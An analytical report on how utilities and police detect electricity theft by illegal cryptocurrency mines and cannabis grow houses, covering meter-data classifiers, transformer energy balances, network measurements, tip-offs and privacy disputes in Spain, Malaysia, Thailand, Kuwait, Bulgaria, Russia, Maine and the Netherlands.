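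To estimate the electricity involved, Coutinho and colleagues ran mining software in a laboratory on three ordinary computers like those at the university. The machines drew 21 to 40 watts each. At 40 watts each, they would use 86 kWh in a month of constant running, about a tenth of what an average US household uses. No one is likely to notice that in a university's electricity bill. The amount of network traffic didn't reveal the mining either, because the mining machines generated about as much as ordinary desktops, or less. The university detected them because it recognised the servers they were contacting.

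The Rio case suggests that mining on a few existing office computers adds too little load to detect from meter data. It doesn't show that meter data would miss a dedicated mining operation, because a 3.5 kW mining rig uses nearly 90 times as much power as one of the Rio computers.

### Hit rates in the field

Naturgy's campaigns are better evidence of how a classifier performs on real customers. Among customers with a contract, the company found a problem in up to 36% of cases. Among people without a contract, it found problems in more than 50% of cases in several campaigns. These people are mainly former customers whose meters are still in place, so any consumption is already suspicious. Coma-Puig and Carmona compare their 36% with a best result of 21% for a similar system at another Spanish utility.

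| Test | Share of thieves or irregular customers caught | Share of alarms or visits that were right |
|---|---|---|
| *EnThM*: forged readings in one household | 99.88% (forged readings) | about 9% |
| Radeef and colleagues: Chinese benchmark | 69% | about 45% |
| Neural network cited by Glauner and colleagues | 29% | 65% |
| Naturgy: customers with a contract, best campaign | unknown | 36% |
| Naturgy: customers without a contract, several campaigns | unknown | over 50% |
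| Hangzhou field trial: 20 customers flagged | unknown | 15% |

The middle column is blank for the field results because technicians didn't inspect everyone else. A campaign can have a high hit rate and still miss most of the theft in a city. Naturgy counts both faulty meters and tampering as hits, since it loses energy either way, so its hit rate for theft alone is lower if any of the hits were faulty meters.

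The Spanish figures are more impressive than they may look, because theft is fairly rare in Spain. Coma-Puig and Carmona mention a study in three Malaysian cities where the estimated fraud rate was 35%. If that means 35% of customers, technicians there could pick addresses at random and do about as well as Naturgy's best campaign among customers with a contract. *A Human-in-the-Loop Approach based on Explainability to Improve NTL Detection* (Coma-Puig and Carmona, 2020) describes another Naturgy dataset, in which about 10,500 cases had a problem and almost 300,000 didn't, a rate of roughly 3.4%. Many visits had nothing to do with suspected theft, so 3.4% isn't a fair baseline for a targeted campaign, but it gives some idea of how hard it is to reach 36%.

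The 36% is also a best result rather than a typical one. In the same paper, Coma-Puig and Carmona say their system did not consistently produce very successful campaigns. They blame this partly on the rarity of fraud and partly on how the company had chosen its past inspections.

### What inspectors never saw

A classifier can only learn from customers that someone has inspected, and inspectors rarely choose customers at random. Glauner and colleagues measured this problem at a Brazilian utility where inspectors had visited about 620,000 of the 3.6 million customers.

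The researchers trained decision trees to predict, from basic customer details, whether inspectors had visited a customer, regardless of what they found. If the inspectors had chosen customers at random, the trees could have done no better than chance. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect prediction, location alone scored 0.22, above the warning level of 0.2 proposed in earlier work. All six details together scored 0.27, while voltage alone scored only 0.07. The inspectors had concentrated on certain neighbourhoods and types of customer, so a classifier trained on their results would be less reliable elsewhere, even with more inspections from the same neighbourhoods.

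In an example from Galicia, the most important feature in Naturgy's model was the customer's town. The history of visits also mattered, but none of the leading features described consumption. The model seems to have learned much more about where inspectors had found problems before than about how thieves use electricity. An illegal mine in a town with no history of theft might therefore get a low score. If the company follows the scores, its technicians will keep returning to the same towns, and their results will strengthen the pattern.

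Coma-Puig and Carmona reduced the problem by training separate models for different regions, tariffs and contract types. They also tried giving more weight to under-represented customers, but the results were inconclusive. *On the Reduction of Biases in Big Data Sets* (2018) reports more success with a framework for correcting such biases, including those related to location. A more direct solution would be to inspect some customers at random, though most visits would find nothing. Naturgy does something similar on a smaller scale by periodically visiting every area. It may also accept poor results from a campaign that finds cases in places with no previous ones.

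Thieves also change their methods, and Rahaman and Idris warn that this can rapidly make a classifier worse. Tests that split customers at random are poor at detecting this because the thieves in the training and test groups come from the same years. Training on data from 2014 and 2015 and testing on thefts that began in 2016 would be harder and more realistic. But Coma-Puig and Carmona avoided splitting by date in their 2020 test because the test group would have contained too many repeat offenders whom the company had recently revisited.

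Very large thefts cause a different problem by distorting a model's predictions. Coma-Puig and Carmona had changed their model to predict how much energy Naturgy could recover from each customer, which helps the company go after the biggest losses. *Quantitative estimation and interpretation of non-technical loss severity in smart grids* supports this kind of approach, noting that a label such as "suspicious" is little help in deciding whether an inspection is worth the cost. But Naturgy's data on apartments and small houses included one case in which the company recovered 260,000 kWh. The next largest was about 50,000 kWh, and a typical customer uses 3,500 kWh a year. This single case distorted the model so much that the time since an earlier, inconclusive visit could add up to 25,000 kWh to a prediction. Coma-Puig and Carmona therefore changed the recorded 260,000 kWh to 66,000.

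That is sensible for finding ordinary household theft, but a mine running on stolen power would be this kind of outlier. The paper doesn't identify what used the electricity. At the time, Spanish rules let the company bill for at most a year of stolen energy. If that limit applied here, the average load was at least 30 kW, about as much as 25 average American homes. An energy balance at the local transformer would probably find such a load better than a classifier trained mostly on much smaller thefts.

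## How utilities found illegal cryptocurrency mines

Governments seldom explain in full how they found an illegal mine. Their statements focus on the seized machines and the value of the stolen electricity, with at most a sentence on the first clue. Still, enough of them mention it to show which signals have led to mines. Kuwait's electricity ministry noticed houses with high, flat consumption. Bulgarian and Malaysian utilities look for missing energy, and Malaysian police also follow heat and noise.

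### Malaysia's search for missing energy

The most complete figures come from Malaysia. In a written reply to parliament in November 2025, the energy minister, Fadillah Yusof, said that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), had identified 13,827 premises that used electricity illegally for mining between 2020 and August 2025. TNB lost RM4.57 billion (about $1.1 billion) over that period, according to The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining* (2025). Mining is legal in Malaysia if the operator obtains the power properly and pays tax, so TNB looks for electricity theft and the gap it leaves in the energy balance, rather than for mining itself.

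TNB is piloting transformer meters at its distribution substations to look for such gaps. A mine with 20 modern rigs draws about 70 kW. In the earlier illustration, a transformer delivered an average of 139 kW to 100 homes, so a theft of this size would be very obvious. TNB can tell from the meter which transformer has the problem, but not which customer. The project was still a pilot when Fadillah described it, so other methods probably found most of the 13,827 premises.

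The company has also installed smart meters, which monitor consumption in real time and help it detect tampering quickly. They are less useful against a bypass, but TNB can combine them with the transformer meters. If a transformer has a large gap and one of the shops it supplies uses almost no electricity, that shop is a sensible one to inspect first.

TNB keeps a central database of property owners and tenants whom it suspects of stealing electricity for mining. It uses the database to plan inspections, according to the ministry, as reported in The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025). The database should help TNB find operators who move from one building to another, as Malaysian officials say they often do. But it has the same weakness as Naturgy's practice of revisiting known thieves in Spain, which worked well but couldn't find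 new ones.

Police and inspectors then look for physical signs. The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid*, a report by Bloomberg, describes drones that fly over rows of shops and abandoned houses looking for unexpected heat. Police on the ground carry handheld sensors that detect irregular power use. Some leads come from residents, who have complained about strange bird noises that turned out to be recordings played to cover the sound of the machines. Drones and sensors cover only a small area at a time, so they are probably most useful where TNB already suspects theft.

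Fadillah said the agencies involved in the raids include the police, the Energy Commission, the tax authority, the communications regulator and the anti-corruption commission. On 19 November 2025 the government also set up a special committee with members from the finance ministry, the central bank and TNB. Its chairman, the deputy energy minister Akmal Nasrullah Mohd Nasir, said the miners could "actually even break our facilities". At the first meeting, on 25 November, members debated whether to recommend banning Bitcoin mining altogether. A ban would make TNB's task harder, because it would also have to find miners who pay for all their electricity.

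Results up to mid-2026 are available only as totals. In July the deputy home minister, Shamsul Anuar, gave parliament the figures reported in The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026). *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* gives the exact numbers as 75,578 machines seized and 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026. Coin-Turk's *Malezya 2022'den mayıs 2026'ya kadar 75 binden fazla kripto madencilik cihazına* reports that he also said the ministry was expanding its use of intelligence and technology to identify risky areas in advance. The totals start almost four years before the committee first met, so they can't show whether it has made a difference.

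The authorities arrested about one person for every five raids. Rigs need little attention, so officers can easily find a room full of machines with nobody in it. The person named on the electricity account may also be a landlord who knows nothing about the mine. For this reason, another deputy energy minister, Abdul Rahman Mohamad, advised landlords in May 2026 to transfer their TNB accounts to their tenants.

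There were also far fewer raids than premises, with about 690 raids a year compared with about 2,440 premises a year that TNB identified over a slightly different period. One raid can cover several premises, TNB may deal with some thefts without the police, and some miners may have left before anyone arrived. The 13,827 premises are therefore better understood as places where TNB found evidence of theft than as working mines that the police shut down.

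### Converting Malaysia's loss into power

The loss of RM4.57 billion gives a rough idea of how much power the miners used:

*Stolen energy = money lost ÷ price per kWh*

At an assumed price of RM0.45 per kWh, the miners stole about 10.2 billion kWh, or 10.2 terawatt-hours (TWh). Over the 49,680 hours from January 2020 to August 2025, they drew an average of about 204 MW. The total works out to an average of about 734,000 kWh at each of the 13,827 premises. If each site ran for one year, its average load was 84 kW, enough for 24 modern rigs.

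The ministry's reply doesn't state the price that TNB used, so the table shows how much the answer depends on it.

| Assumed price per kWh | Stolen energy | Average power over the whole period | Average per premises, if each ran for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM0.30 | 15.2 TWh | 307 MW | 126 kW |
| RM0.45 | 10.2 TWh | 204 MW | 84 kW |
| RM0.60 | 7.6 TWh | 153 MW | 63 kW |

A case in the southern state of Johor can be used to check the price of RM0.45 per kWh. In July 2026 police raided four rented premises there, seized 71 machines and arrested a manager and two technicians, according to The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026). The theft had lasted about a month and cost an estimated $16,600. If each machine drew 3.5 kW, the premises used about 179,000 kWh in that time. The loss is then about 9 US cents per kWh, or a little under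 RM0.40 at the exchange rate implied by the ministry's totals. This suggests that RM0.45 is about right, although the implied price would be higher if the machines were older and drew less power.

The raids provide a rough check on the size of a mine. An average of 25 machines per raid would draw about 87 kW, close to the 84 kW in the table. The agreement is partly luck, because the 84 kW figure assumes that the average mine ran for a year, and nobody has published how long it actually ran. The same energy would imply a load of 168 kW over six months or 42 kW over two years.

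Two houses that officials inspected in May 2026 suggest that some thefts last longer than a year. Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026) reports that the two houses together caused losses of about RM34,000 a month. That is RM17,000 per house, or a load of around 52 kW at RM0.45 per kWh. At that rate, one house would take 19 months to reach the average loss for TNB's 13,827 premises, which was about RM330,000. Either the average mine was larger than these houses or it ran for well over a year.

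All these figures rest on estimates by TNB. When a miner bypasses the meter, the stolen energy is not measured, so the company has to estimate the load and the starting date. Assuming that a mine ran for twelve months when it ran for six doubles the estimated loss. The national average of about 200 MW could easily be wrong by a third or more, and it leaves out mines that TNB never found.

The Johor example also shows why miners steal electricity. The machines reportedly earned the equivalent of €17,200 to €21,500 in a month while using electricity worth about €14,500. Paying for that electricity would have taken between two-thirds and five-sixths of the income, before rent, wages and the cost of the machines.

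### More cases or more searching?

*How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026), a report by the German broadcaster DW carried by Malaysiakini, describes the growth of this theft. Antena 3's *Cum fură minerii ilegali de Bitcoin curent*, a Romanian account of the same reporting, reports from Malaysian energy ministry figures that recorded cases rose from 610 in 2018 to 2,397 in 2024. The authorities had logged about 3,000 more by early October 2025, according to the Bloomberg report.

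The fourfold increase in cases is not a reliable measure of growth in mining, because a case is counted only when somebody finds a mine, and TNB now has more ways of finding them. It has new meters and a list of suspects, and DW reported in 2025 that police had been conducting raids with energy regulators and anti-corruption officials since January of that year. More inspections would raise the number of cases even if the number of mines stayed the same.

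The total for 2020 to August 2025 also suggests that the rise wasn't steady. Even if 3,000 of the 13,827 premises are from 2025, the other five years averaged about 2,170 each. If each case is one premises, most of the increase from 610 must have happened well before 2024. After that increase, the numbers look fairly level until 2025.

In May 2026, Abdul Rahman put the annual loss at RM700 million, while the earlier total averages about RM806 million a year. Theft may have fallen, or the ministry may have calculated the two figures differently. To distinguish growth in mining from growth in enforcement, TNB would have to publish the number of inspections each year and how many found nothing.

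### Bulgaria's inspections and Russia's disconnected line

The Bulgarian utility ERM Zapad publishes its inspection figures. It investigates losses that exceed the normal technical 2–3%. In the first ten months of 2025, it carried out 102,686 checks and recorded 999 violations, or about 1% of checks, according to Money.bg. In all of 2024, it carried out 93,444 checks and recorded 1,469 violations, or 1.6%.

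These rates are far below the 36% that Naturgy achieved in its best campaign among customers with a contract, but the comparison isn't fair because ERM Zapad's total probably includes many routine checks of customers it had no reason to suspect. ERM Zapad sees the fall in violations as partly a success. It has replaced old meters with electronic ones and moved them to the edge of the property, which made petty theft harder, and the thefts that remain are fewer and larger.

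A single large mine can use more electricity than hundreds of ordinary thefts and still be missing from the usual statistics. The 1.5–2 MW mine in the village of Herakovo, near Slivnitsa, produced cryptocurrency worth more than 1.5 million leva in about two and a half months. If it ran continuously, it used between 2.7 and 3.7 million kWh in that time. ERM Zapad billed all its business customers together for only 1.8 million kWh of unrecorded use in the first ten months of 2025, so that total evidently excludes the mine.

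Another mine, in a former shoe factory in Kyustendil, earned more than 1.3 million leva in less than two months. ERM Zapad presents both cases as results of a system that now checks for losses every day, though it doesn't say what first alerted it to either mine. If the daily checks did expose them, they did so quite quickly compared with the Thai cases below. The company also used the same technology to find an illegal distillery in Petrich that was stealing 150 to 200 kWh a day, an average of only 6 to 8 kW. The company could tell from the meter data that someone was stealing, but inspectors had to visit to learn why.

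A mining centre in Ust-Ilimsk, in Russia's Irkutsk region, owed more than 300,000 roubles when the grid company cut off its power on 30 January. The first sign of reconnection came from the metering system, which recorded electricity use on the disconnected line. An unscheduled inspection then confirmed that staff had restored the supply. Komsomolskaya Pravda reports that the unauthorised electricity was worth more than 1.1 million roubles. The grid company asked the authorities to open a criminal case.

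The company disconnected the mine over the unpaid bill, already knowing it was there, and meter data revealed the theft that followed. Detecting power use on a disconnected line requires no model of normal behaviour or estimate of technical loss, but this method cannot find a mine that the company has never disconnected.

### Thai warehouses with small bills

Thailand has found larger mines than the other countries, and the operators of at least one stole power for more than a year. Engineers at a Provincial Electricity Authority (PEA) office noticed unusual consumption at several warehouses in Samut Sakhon, near Bangkok. The PEA is the state utility for most of the country outside the capital. In July 2026 it and the Department of Special Investigation, which handles serious crime, raided seven locations and seized about 1,900 machines. The prime minister announced a loss of more than 280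 million baht, according to the public broadcaster Thai PBS (2026).

The PEA's governor said that a lawful mine with about 2,000 machines would pay around 22 million baht a month, while these warehouses had paid 10,000 to 25,000. Thai Examiner's *Electricity firm lost 280 million baht in stolen power to organised crime* (2026) gives a tariff of about 4 baht per kWh, so 22 million baht buys 5.5 million kWh. That is an average of 7.6 MW, or 3.8 kW per machine. At that rate, the 1,900 machines in the warehouses would have drawn about 7.3 MW, not far below the 10 MW computing site in the earlier comparison.

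At that rate, the 280 million baht of stolen electricity corresponds to a little over 13 months of continuous running, which fits the investigators' belief that the mines had operated for more than a year. Calculation suggests that comparing the energy delivered through a feeder or substation with the energy billed should reveal a 7 MW theft within weeks. The reports don't explain what the engineers noticed or when. The theft may have lasted so long because nobody routinely made this comparison, or because somebody saw the gap and kept quiet.

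An earlier Thai case makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. The DSI seized 3,642 machines from a network that had stolen more than 1 billion baht of electricity, then accused three current PEA officials and one recent retiree of helping it. The Thaiger's *DSI uncovers 4 PEA officials linked to illegal crypto mining* reports that the four allegedly supplied electricity and transformers and monitored the load to help the mine escape detection. Each allegedly received between 100,000 and more than 400,000 baht a month. The PEA suspended the officials, and the DSI said it would send the case to the national anti-corruption commission.

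At 3.8 kW per machine, this network would have drawn nearly 14 MW, and 1 billion baht would pay for about two years of its electricity. If the accusations are true, the miners were paying PEA staff, so better meters would have helped only if the readings had also gone to someone outside the scheme. The DSI is examining whether public servants were involved in Samut Sakhon too.

The PEA evidently depends on the DSI to turn a suspicious reading into a criminal case. In February 2025 its deputy governor led a delegation to thank the DSI for its help with searches (Department of Special Investigation, *PEA executives expressed gratitude to DSI for crackdowns on illegal Bitcoin mining*, 2025). That year the DSI broke up three large networks and seized more than 6,390 machines.

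Smaller mines have been found in other ways. On 21 June 2026 officials raided 14 sites in five north-eastern provinces and seized 315 machines, about 22 per site. A deputy government spokesperson said that unusual consumption and frequent power cuts had led them to suspect mining, according to Coin-Turk's *Taylandlı yetkililer, 5 kuzeydoğu eyaletinde düzenlenen baskınlarda 315 Bitcoin madencilik cihazına*. The authorities calculated about 35 million baht in unpaid electricity and another 5.38 million in penalties. Power cuts are a poor way to find a mine, because they have many other causes and begin only when the equipment is already under strain, but they do show a utility which part of its network to examine.

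Unlike the mines in Kuwait, a mine in Pathum Thani province, north of Bangkok, had unusually low metered use. Police found 18 machines on the third floor of a building that looked abandoned. Thai Examiner's *Bitcoin mining soundproofed room found in Pathum Thani derelict building by police* (2026) says the monthly bill of 35.62 baht immediately stood out to investigators. At 4 baht per kWh, that bill covers about 9 kWh, while 18 modern rigs would use about 45,000 kWh a month. Yet police believe the theft had already lasted more than two years when they found the machines.

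A utility would expect a bill of 35 baht for an empty building, so the bill becomes suspicious only when someone knows that the building is in use or notices that the transformer supplies more electricity than the meters record. Naturgy's rule for meters with no consumption had the same problem.

### Kuwaiti miners who paid their bills

Miners in Kuwait had little reason to steal electricity, because households pay 2 fils per kWh, about two-thirds of a US cent, and the state pays the rest.

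The tariff figure comes from Gulf News' *Kuwait vows legal action against power overuse*, which cites a newspaper report based on sources at the electricity ministry. At that rate, a house that used 100,000 kWh in a month would owe only 200 dinars, or about $650. A miner could easily pay that in full, so the ministry had to look for suspicious consumption instead of missing energy.

In April 2025 the ministry noticed an unusual rise in demand and inspected Al-Wafrah, a residential area in the south. It identified about 100 homes, some of which had used more than 100,000 kWh in March, around 20 times as much as their neighbours. Arab Times' *100 Homes in Al-Wafra Caught Using Power for Crypto Mining* (2025) quotes the ministry's finding that the homes' consumption barely changed between day and night or from season to season, the flat load profile one would expect from a mine. The lack of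 seasonal change implies that some homes had been mining for many months before the inspection.

Using 100,000 kWh over the 744 hours of March requires an average of 134 kW, enough to run 38 modern rigs. The neighbours' 5,000 kWh is also high, nearly six times what an average US household uses. Sacramento's threshold of 2,800 kWh a month would have flagged both the neighbours and the miners, so the comparison with nearby homes was needed to tell them apart.

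The ministry compared smart-meter data with typical household use, and the communications regulator helped trace internet addresses linked to mining. Internet records help distinguish miners from households that use a lot of air conditioning, since those households have no reason to contact a mining service. The Times Kuwait's *MEW cuts power supply to crypto mining homes, amid legal crackdown* reports that miners often paid their bills regularly to avoid suspicion. The ministry cut power to homes after confirming its suspicions.

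Kuwait had banned cryptocurrency trading but had no law about mining, according to The Star's *Kuwait cracks down on cryptocurrency mining amid power crisis* (2025), a Reuters report. The interior ministry still called mining illegal, and one of its officials argued that no business could operate without a licence. Arab Times' *26 cryptocurrency miners detained in Kuwait's latest crackdown* says the defendants denied the charges and that 47 homes were seized in Ahmadi Governorate, which includes Al-Wafrah. It isn't clear how many of these homes were among the original 100, so the hit rate is unknown.

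The ministry said that consumption in Al-Wafrah fell by 55% after the raids. Arab Times' *Kuwait saves 15M dinars in energy costs with crypto mining crackdown* (2025) gives the load at the area's main transformer stations as 85 MW before and 36 MW afterwards, despite rising temperatures. That 49 MW fall is very large for 100 homes, averaging 490 kW, or 140 rigs, in each. If every home had used 100,000 kWh a month, together they would have drawn only 13.4 MW, about a quarter of the fall.

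Some homes may have used much more than 100,000 kWh, and other miners may have switched off when they heard about the raids. A house can also hold more than 38 rigs. Arab Times' *362 Crypto Mining Devices Seized From Five Homes in Kuwait's Sabah Al-Ahmad* (2026) describes a later seizure that averaged 72 devices per home, which would draw about 250 kW if they were modern rigs. Even at that size, 100 homes would account for only about half of the fall. The two load figures may also come from different times of day.

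Gulf News' *Kuwait arrests 1,253 in nationwide security crackdown* reports the ministry's claim that load across the whole of Farwaniya Governorate fell by 60% after it disconnected about 1,200 illegally occupied homes, with no mention of mining. That is hard to believe, and it is a reason for caution about the ministry's other figures. Mining probably did use a large share of Al-Wafrah's electricity, but the exact percentage deserves less confidence than the ministry's description of the homes' load profiles.

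Digital Watch's *Kuwait cracks down on illegal crypto mining operations* cites more than 1,000 suspected mining sites across Kuwait. Closing a mine doesn't always stop its operator. One man arrested in Sabah Al-Ahmad admitted that he had resumed mining 15 days after an earlier sweep, according to Gulf News' *Kuwaiti arrested for illegal cryptocurrency mining operation in Sabah Al Ahmad City*.

### Grid data, tip-offs and unknown clues

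The table separates the first reported clue from the evidence investigators gathered later. Where a source gives only the number of machines, the load is estimated by assuming 3.5 kW per machine.

| Case | First clue reported | Approximate load | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ust-Ilimsk, Russia | Use on a disconnected line | Not reported | Criminal complaint |
| Al-Wafrah, Kuwait | High, flat household use | Over 134 kW at the largest homes | Power cut off, prosecutions |
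| Samut Sakhon, Thailand | Unusual consumption | 7,300 kW | About 1,900 machines seized |
| North-eastern Thailand | Unusual consumption and power cuts | 1,100 kW at 14 places | 315 machines seized |
| Pathum Thani, Thailand | Very low bill | 63 kW | 18 machines found |
| Herakovo, Bulgaria | Not reported, probably losses | 1,500–2,000 kW | Mine uncovered |
| Johor, Malaysia | Not reported | 250 kW at four premises | 71 machines seized, three arrests |
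| Perm, Russia | Not reported | 77 kW | Criminal case |

The Perm case began when the regional grid company, Rosseti Ural, asked the authorities to act against a 22-machine mine in a garage. EnergyLand, a Russian energy news site, puts the damage at more than 6 million roubles. Even at an assumed price of 10 roubles per kWh, 22 modern rigs would take about 11 months to use that much electricity. The company's involvement suggests that it noticed the theft first, but a neighbour could equally have reported the garage to it.

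Utilities also have a reason to publicise cases where their equipment worked. A manager at the Irkutsk grid company described the Ust-Ilimsk theft as a vivid example of what smart metering can do. Utilities have less reason to publicise a mine that a landlord found by accident. Grid data may therefore play a part in a larger share of published cases than of all enforcement cases.

Tip-offs also help. Malaysian residents report noise, and Abdul Rahman has asked the public to report suspicious electricity use. Publicity can have a similar effect. Miners occupied part of the nearly empty ElementX Mall on the Strait of Malacca from early 2022 and left only after a TikTok video of the operation went viral. None of the cases in the table began with a fire, although Abdul Rahman warned that illegal connections and overloaded circuits could cause one.

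In June 2026 Iran's deputy energy minister, Mostafa Mashhadi, said the government planned to identify and shut down illegal mines and would pay rewards to people who reported them. *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (Combs, 2026) describes the rewards as part of an effort to relieve the grid. CoinGeek's *Illegal crypto mining threatens Iran's power grid* says that the electricity to mine one bitcoin in Iran costs about $1,324 and that a bitcoin can take up to 155,000 kWh to mine, which implies a price of roughly one US cent per kWh.

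Mashhadi's statement is evidence of a policy, but it doesn't establish how many mines Iran has found or how many of those were found through tips. The rewards suggest that officials don't expect to find every mine from grid data. Rewards probably work best in towns, where neighbours can hear the fans, and much less well for remote buildings that only the people working there visit regularly.

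## How utilities and police found cannabis grow houses

Some cannabis growers, such as those in rural Maine, pay for their electricity, so their bills show how much they use. In the Netherlands, Spain and Britain, growers more often steal it, and they have been detected through cable measurements, blown fuses and neighbours' flickering lights. But in all four places, police often suspected an address before anyone examined its electricity use.

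### Maine's subpoenas

The house in Maine whose monthly bill rose from about $300 to nearly $9,000 must have stood out in its utility's records. But utilities in Maine give customer data to law enforcement only when they receive a formal subpoena, according to Insurance Journal (2024). Police therefore had to suspect an address before asking for its records.

Arrian Myrick-Stockdell, a lawyer for the Maine utility Versant Power, told regulators that the subpoenas it received sometimes covered 50 locations each. But Bangor Daily News (2024) reported a total of more than 50 locations, and Maine Public (2024), citing the company's filings, reported "at least 50" so far. If those totals are right, one or two large requests could account for most of the locations. Central Maine Power declined to say how many subpoenas it had received.

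In 2024 Versant proposed letting utilities report suspected grow houses without waiting for a subpoena. Myrick-Stockdell said the company had "a very high success rate" in identifying grow houses but no way to tell the police about them. Versant was also worried about fires. Some of the houses used far more power than their wiring could safely carry, and meter readers had found meters hotter than 500°F (260°C), a company representative told News Center Maine.

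Police supported the proposal, as did Susan Collins, a US senator for Maine. Dale Lancaster, the sheriff of Somerset County, whose deputies had searched 21 cannabis operations, called it a "good first step". Privacy groups strongly opposed it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that handing over customers' information without probable cause, a warrant or judicial review would be unconstitutional. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union compared a utility searching through its customers' data to an illegal dragnet. Central Maine Power also opposed the change, although it would have gained the same freedom to report.

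Versant replied that its report alone would not justify a raid. Police would still need to gather evidence for a search warrant, and would drop the case if they found a lawful reason for the high consumption. This would protect innocent customers from home searches, but police could still look into their electricity use.

On 13 August 2024 the Maine Public Utilities Commission voted 3–0 against the idea, which was part of a broader set of changes to consumer protection rules, according to the Sun Journal. Chairman Philip Bartlett said customers might have legitimate reasons for high usage and such broad criteria would probably violate the privacy of many innocent people. Commissioner Patrick Scully thought identifying suspects was a job for law enforcement. The subpoena requirement therefore stayed in place.

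Versant's success rate is hard to evaluate because the reports don't give a figure or explain how the company measured it. If the rate covers only addresses that police had already asked about, it would be a poor guide to how well a search of all Versant's customers would work. In the earlier illustration, where one home in 1,000 was a grow house, only 7% of the screen's alarms were correct. If half of the 50 addresses in a subpoena were grow houses, about 99% of the same screen's alarms would be correct.

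A threshold near 37,000 kWh a month would raise far fewer false alarms than Sacramento's threshold of 2,800 kWh, because few homes use anywhere near that much electricity. Derek Davidson, a member of the commission's staff, raised the possibility of a threshold but noted that some legitimate customers "just have astronomical usage". A high threshold would also miss any grower who lit only one or two rooms.

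### Dutch farms that never reach the meter

Dutch growers often bypass the meter, according to NL Times' *Energy theft on the rise due to high prices* (2022). A rule like the one Versant wanted would miss these farms because their bills look ordinary.

A grow house's power use can still reveal it by disturbing the neighbours' supply. In November 2026, residents of Sellingen, a village in the north-east, complained to the grid operator Enexis after their lights had flickered for a week. Enexis's engineer soon suspected that someone was stealing power for a cannabis farm. Enexis told the police, who checked several homes on the same part of the network and found about 550 plants in a shed, according to Westerwolde Actueel's *Knipperende lampen leiden politie naar hennepkwekerij in Sellingen* (2026).

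Grid operators can also search for farms with a network measurement, which the Dutch call a *netmeting*. The operator records the load on a cable that supplies a small group of buildings, usually over several days, and looks for the regular switching of grow lamps. A meter bypass doesn't hide the lamps from this measurement.

Suppose nine homes share a cable and each uses 300 kWh a month. Together they draw an average of 3.75 kW. If a grower in one of them switches on ten 1,000-watt lamps, the load on the cable rises by 10 kW at once, to almost four times the average.

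When lamps come on at six in the evening, many households are also cooking and turning on lights. A sharp drop at six in the morning is more distinctive because consumption normally starts to rise around then. An electric car on a timer could also add several kilowatts overnight, but it would normally stop charging when the battery was full instead of at the same time each morning. The measurement can't show which of the nine homes contains the lamps.

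### A network measurement in court

A ruling by the Gerechtshof 's-Hertogenbosch (2018), a Dutch court of appeal, describes how police dealt with that last problem. On 21 March 2016 they received a tip through the anonymous crime line Meld Misdaad Anoniem. The caller strongly suspected a cannabis farm at one or both of two addresses in the same street, and mentioned the smell of cannabis and frequent short visits.

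Nine properties shared the main cable that supplied the two houses. Measurements of the cable in late May and September both suggested that two cannabis farms were operating on it. On 6 October an infrared measurement showed a striking difference in temperature between two pipes on the roof of the first house, but no extreme heat sources at the second. A third network measurement, from 7 to 10 October, showed a load switching on at about 18:00 and off at about 06:00. A fraud inspector at Enexis said this pattern matched grow lamps on timers.

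Police entered the first house on 11 October and found a working farm. The measurement showed much more power flowing through the cable than that farm was using, so they went on to the second house the same day and found 16 grow lamps, 20 transformers, fans and pots.

The second householder's lawyer argued that the police had too little evidence to enter, so the court should exclude everything they found. The court disagreed, holding that the police had a reasonable suspicion based on the anonymous report, the network measurements and the power still unaccounted for after they found the first farm. It added that the householder had consented to the entry and the search, so the argument would have failed anyway.

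The ruling supports using network measurements together with a specific tip as grounds for a search, but it doesn't establish that measurements alone would be enough. The court convicted the man of possessing equipment that he knew was meant for professional growing, and fined him €500. It didn't use the measurements to prove that he had been growing cannabis.

The measurement may have been wrong about the second house. The ruling mentions no plants there and doesn't say whether the lamps had been running. If they were off, something else on the cable was using the extra power, possibly in one of the seven homes that nobody had reported.

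Dutch police have more freedom to act on this kind of suspicion than police in Maine. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, a minister explained that Article 9 of the Opium Act lets police enter a home once an assistant public prosecutor authorises it. Members had also asked how many defendants in 2012 and 2013 had received a lighter sentence or an acquittal because of procedural errors, even though there had clearly been a cannabis farm. The minister said the prosecution service and the courts had no figures on this. It is therefore hard to know how often Dutch judges reject such searches.

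The appeal court didn't discuss the privacy of the other households on the cable, because the defence had argued only that the suspicion was too weak. A combined measurement of nine homes reveals less about each household than its own meter data would. But it also includes people nobody suspects, which was one of the objections to Versant's proposal.

### Fewer tips and fewer Dutch farms

Netbeheer Nederland, the association of Dutch grid operators, has published totals for cannabis farms caught stealing electricity. The table lists the totals reported in NL Times' *Fewer pot plantations broken up, but power theft rising* (2015), DutchNews' *Busted marijuana growers stole €60m worth of electricity* (2020) and NL Times' *Sharp decrease in illegal cannabis plantations caught stealing electricity last year* (2023), and adds the average per farm.

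| Year | Farms caught stealing power | Electricity stolen | Average per farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 4,676 | 147 million kWh | 31,000 kWh |
| 2019 | 2,300 | 114 million kWh | 50,000 kWh |
| 2021 | 1,800 | 111 million kWh | 62,000 kWh |
| 2022 | 1,060 | at least 75 million kWh | 71,000 kWh |

The number of farms found fell by 77% between 2014 and 2022. Netbeheer Nederland's spokesperson, Theo Scholte, warned that this didn't mean there were fewer farms. Grid operators were receiving remarkably few reports, including through the police's anonymous line, and he thought people had become less willing to report farms. Stedin, the grid operator for the Rotterdam, The Hague and Utrecht regions, believes that growers have become better at hiding. It can locate a farm through the energy network only "in some cases", according to NL Times.

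If Scholte is right, most Dutch detections have depended on tips from the public rather than on measurements, because operators that could find the farms from their own data would not find far fewer of them when the tips stopped.

The average theft per farm more than doubled over the same period. Growers may now be building bigger farms, or farms may be running longer before anyone finds them, which would fit with the fall in reports. A change in the mix of clues that lead to farms could also raise the average, because large farms are more likely than small ones to disturb the grid and so might still be found without a tip.

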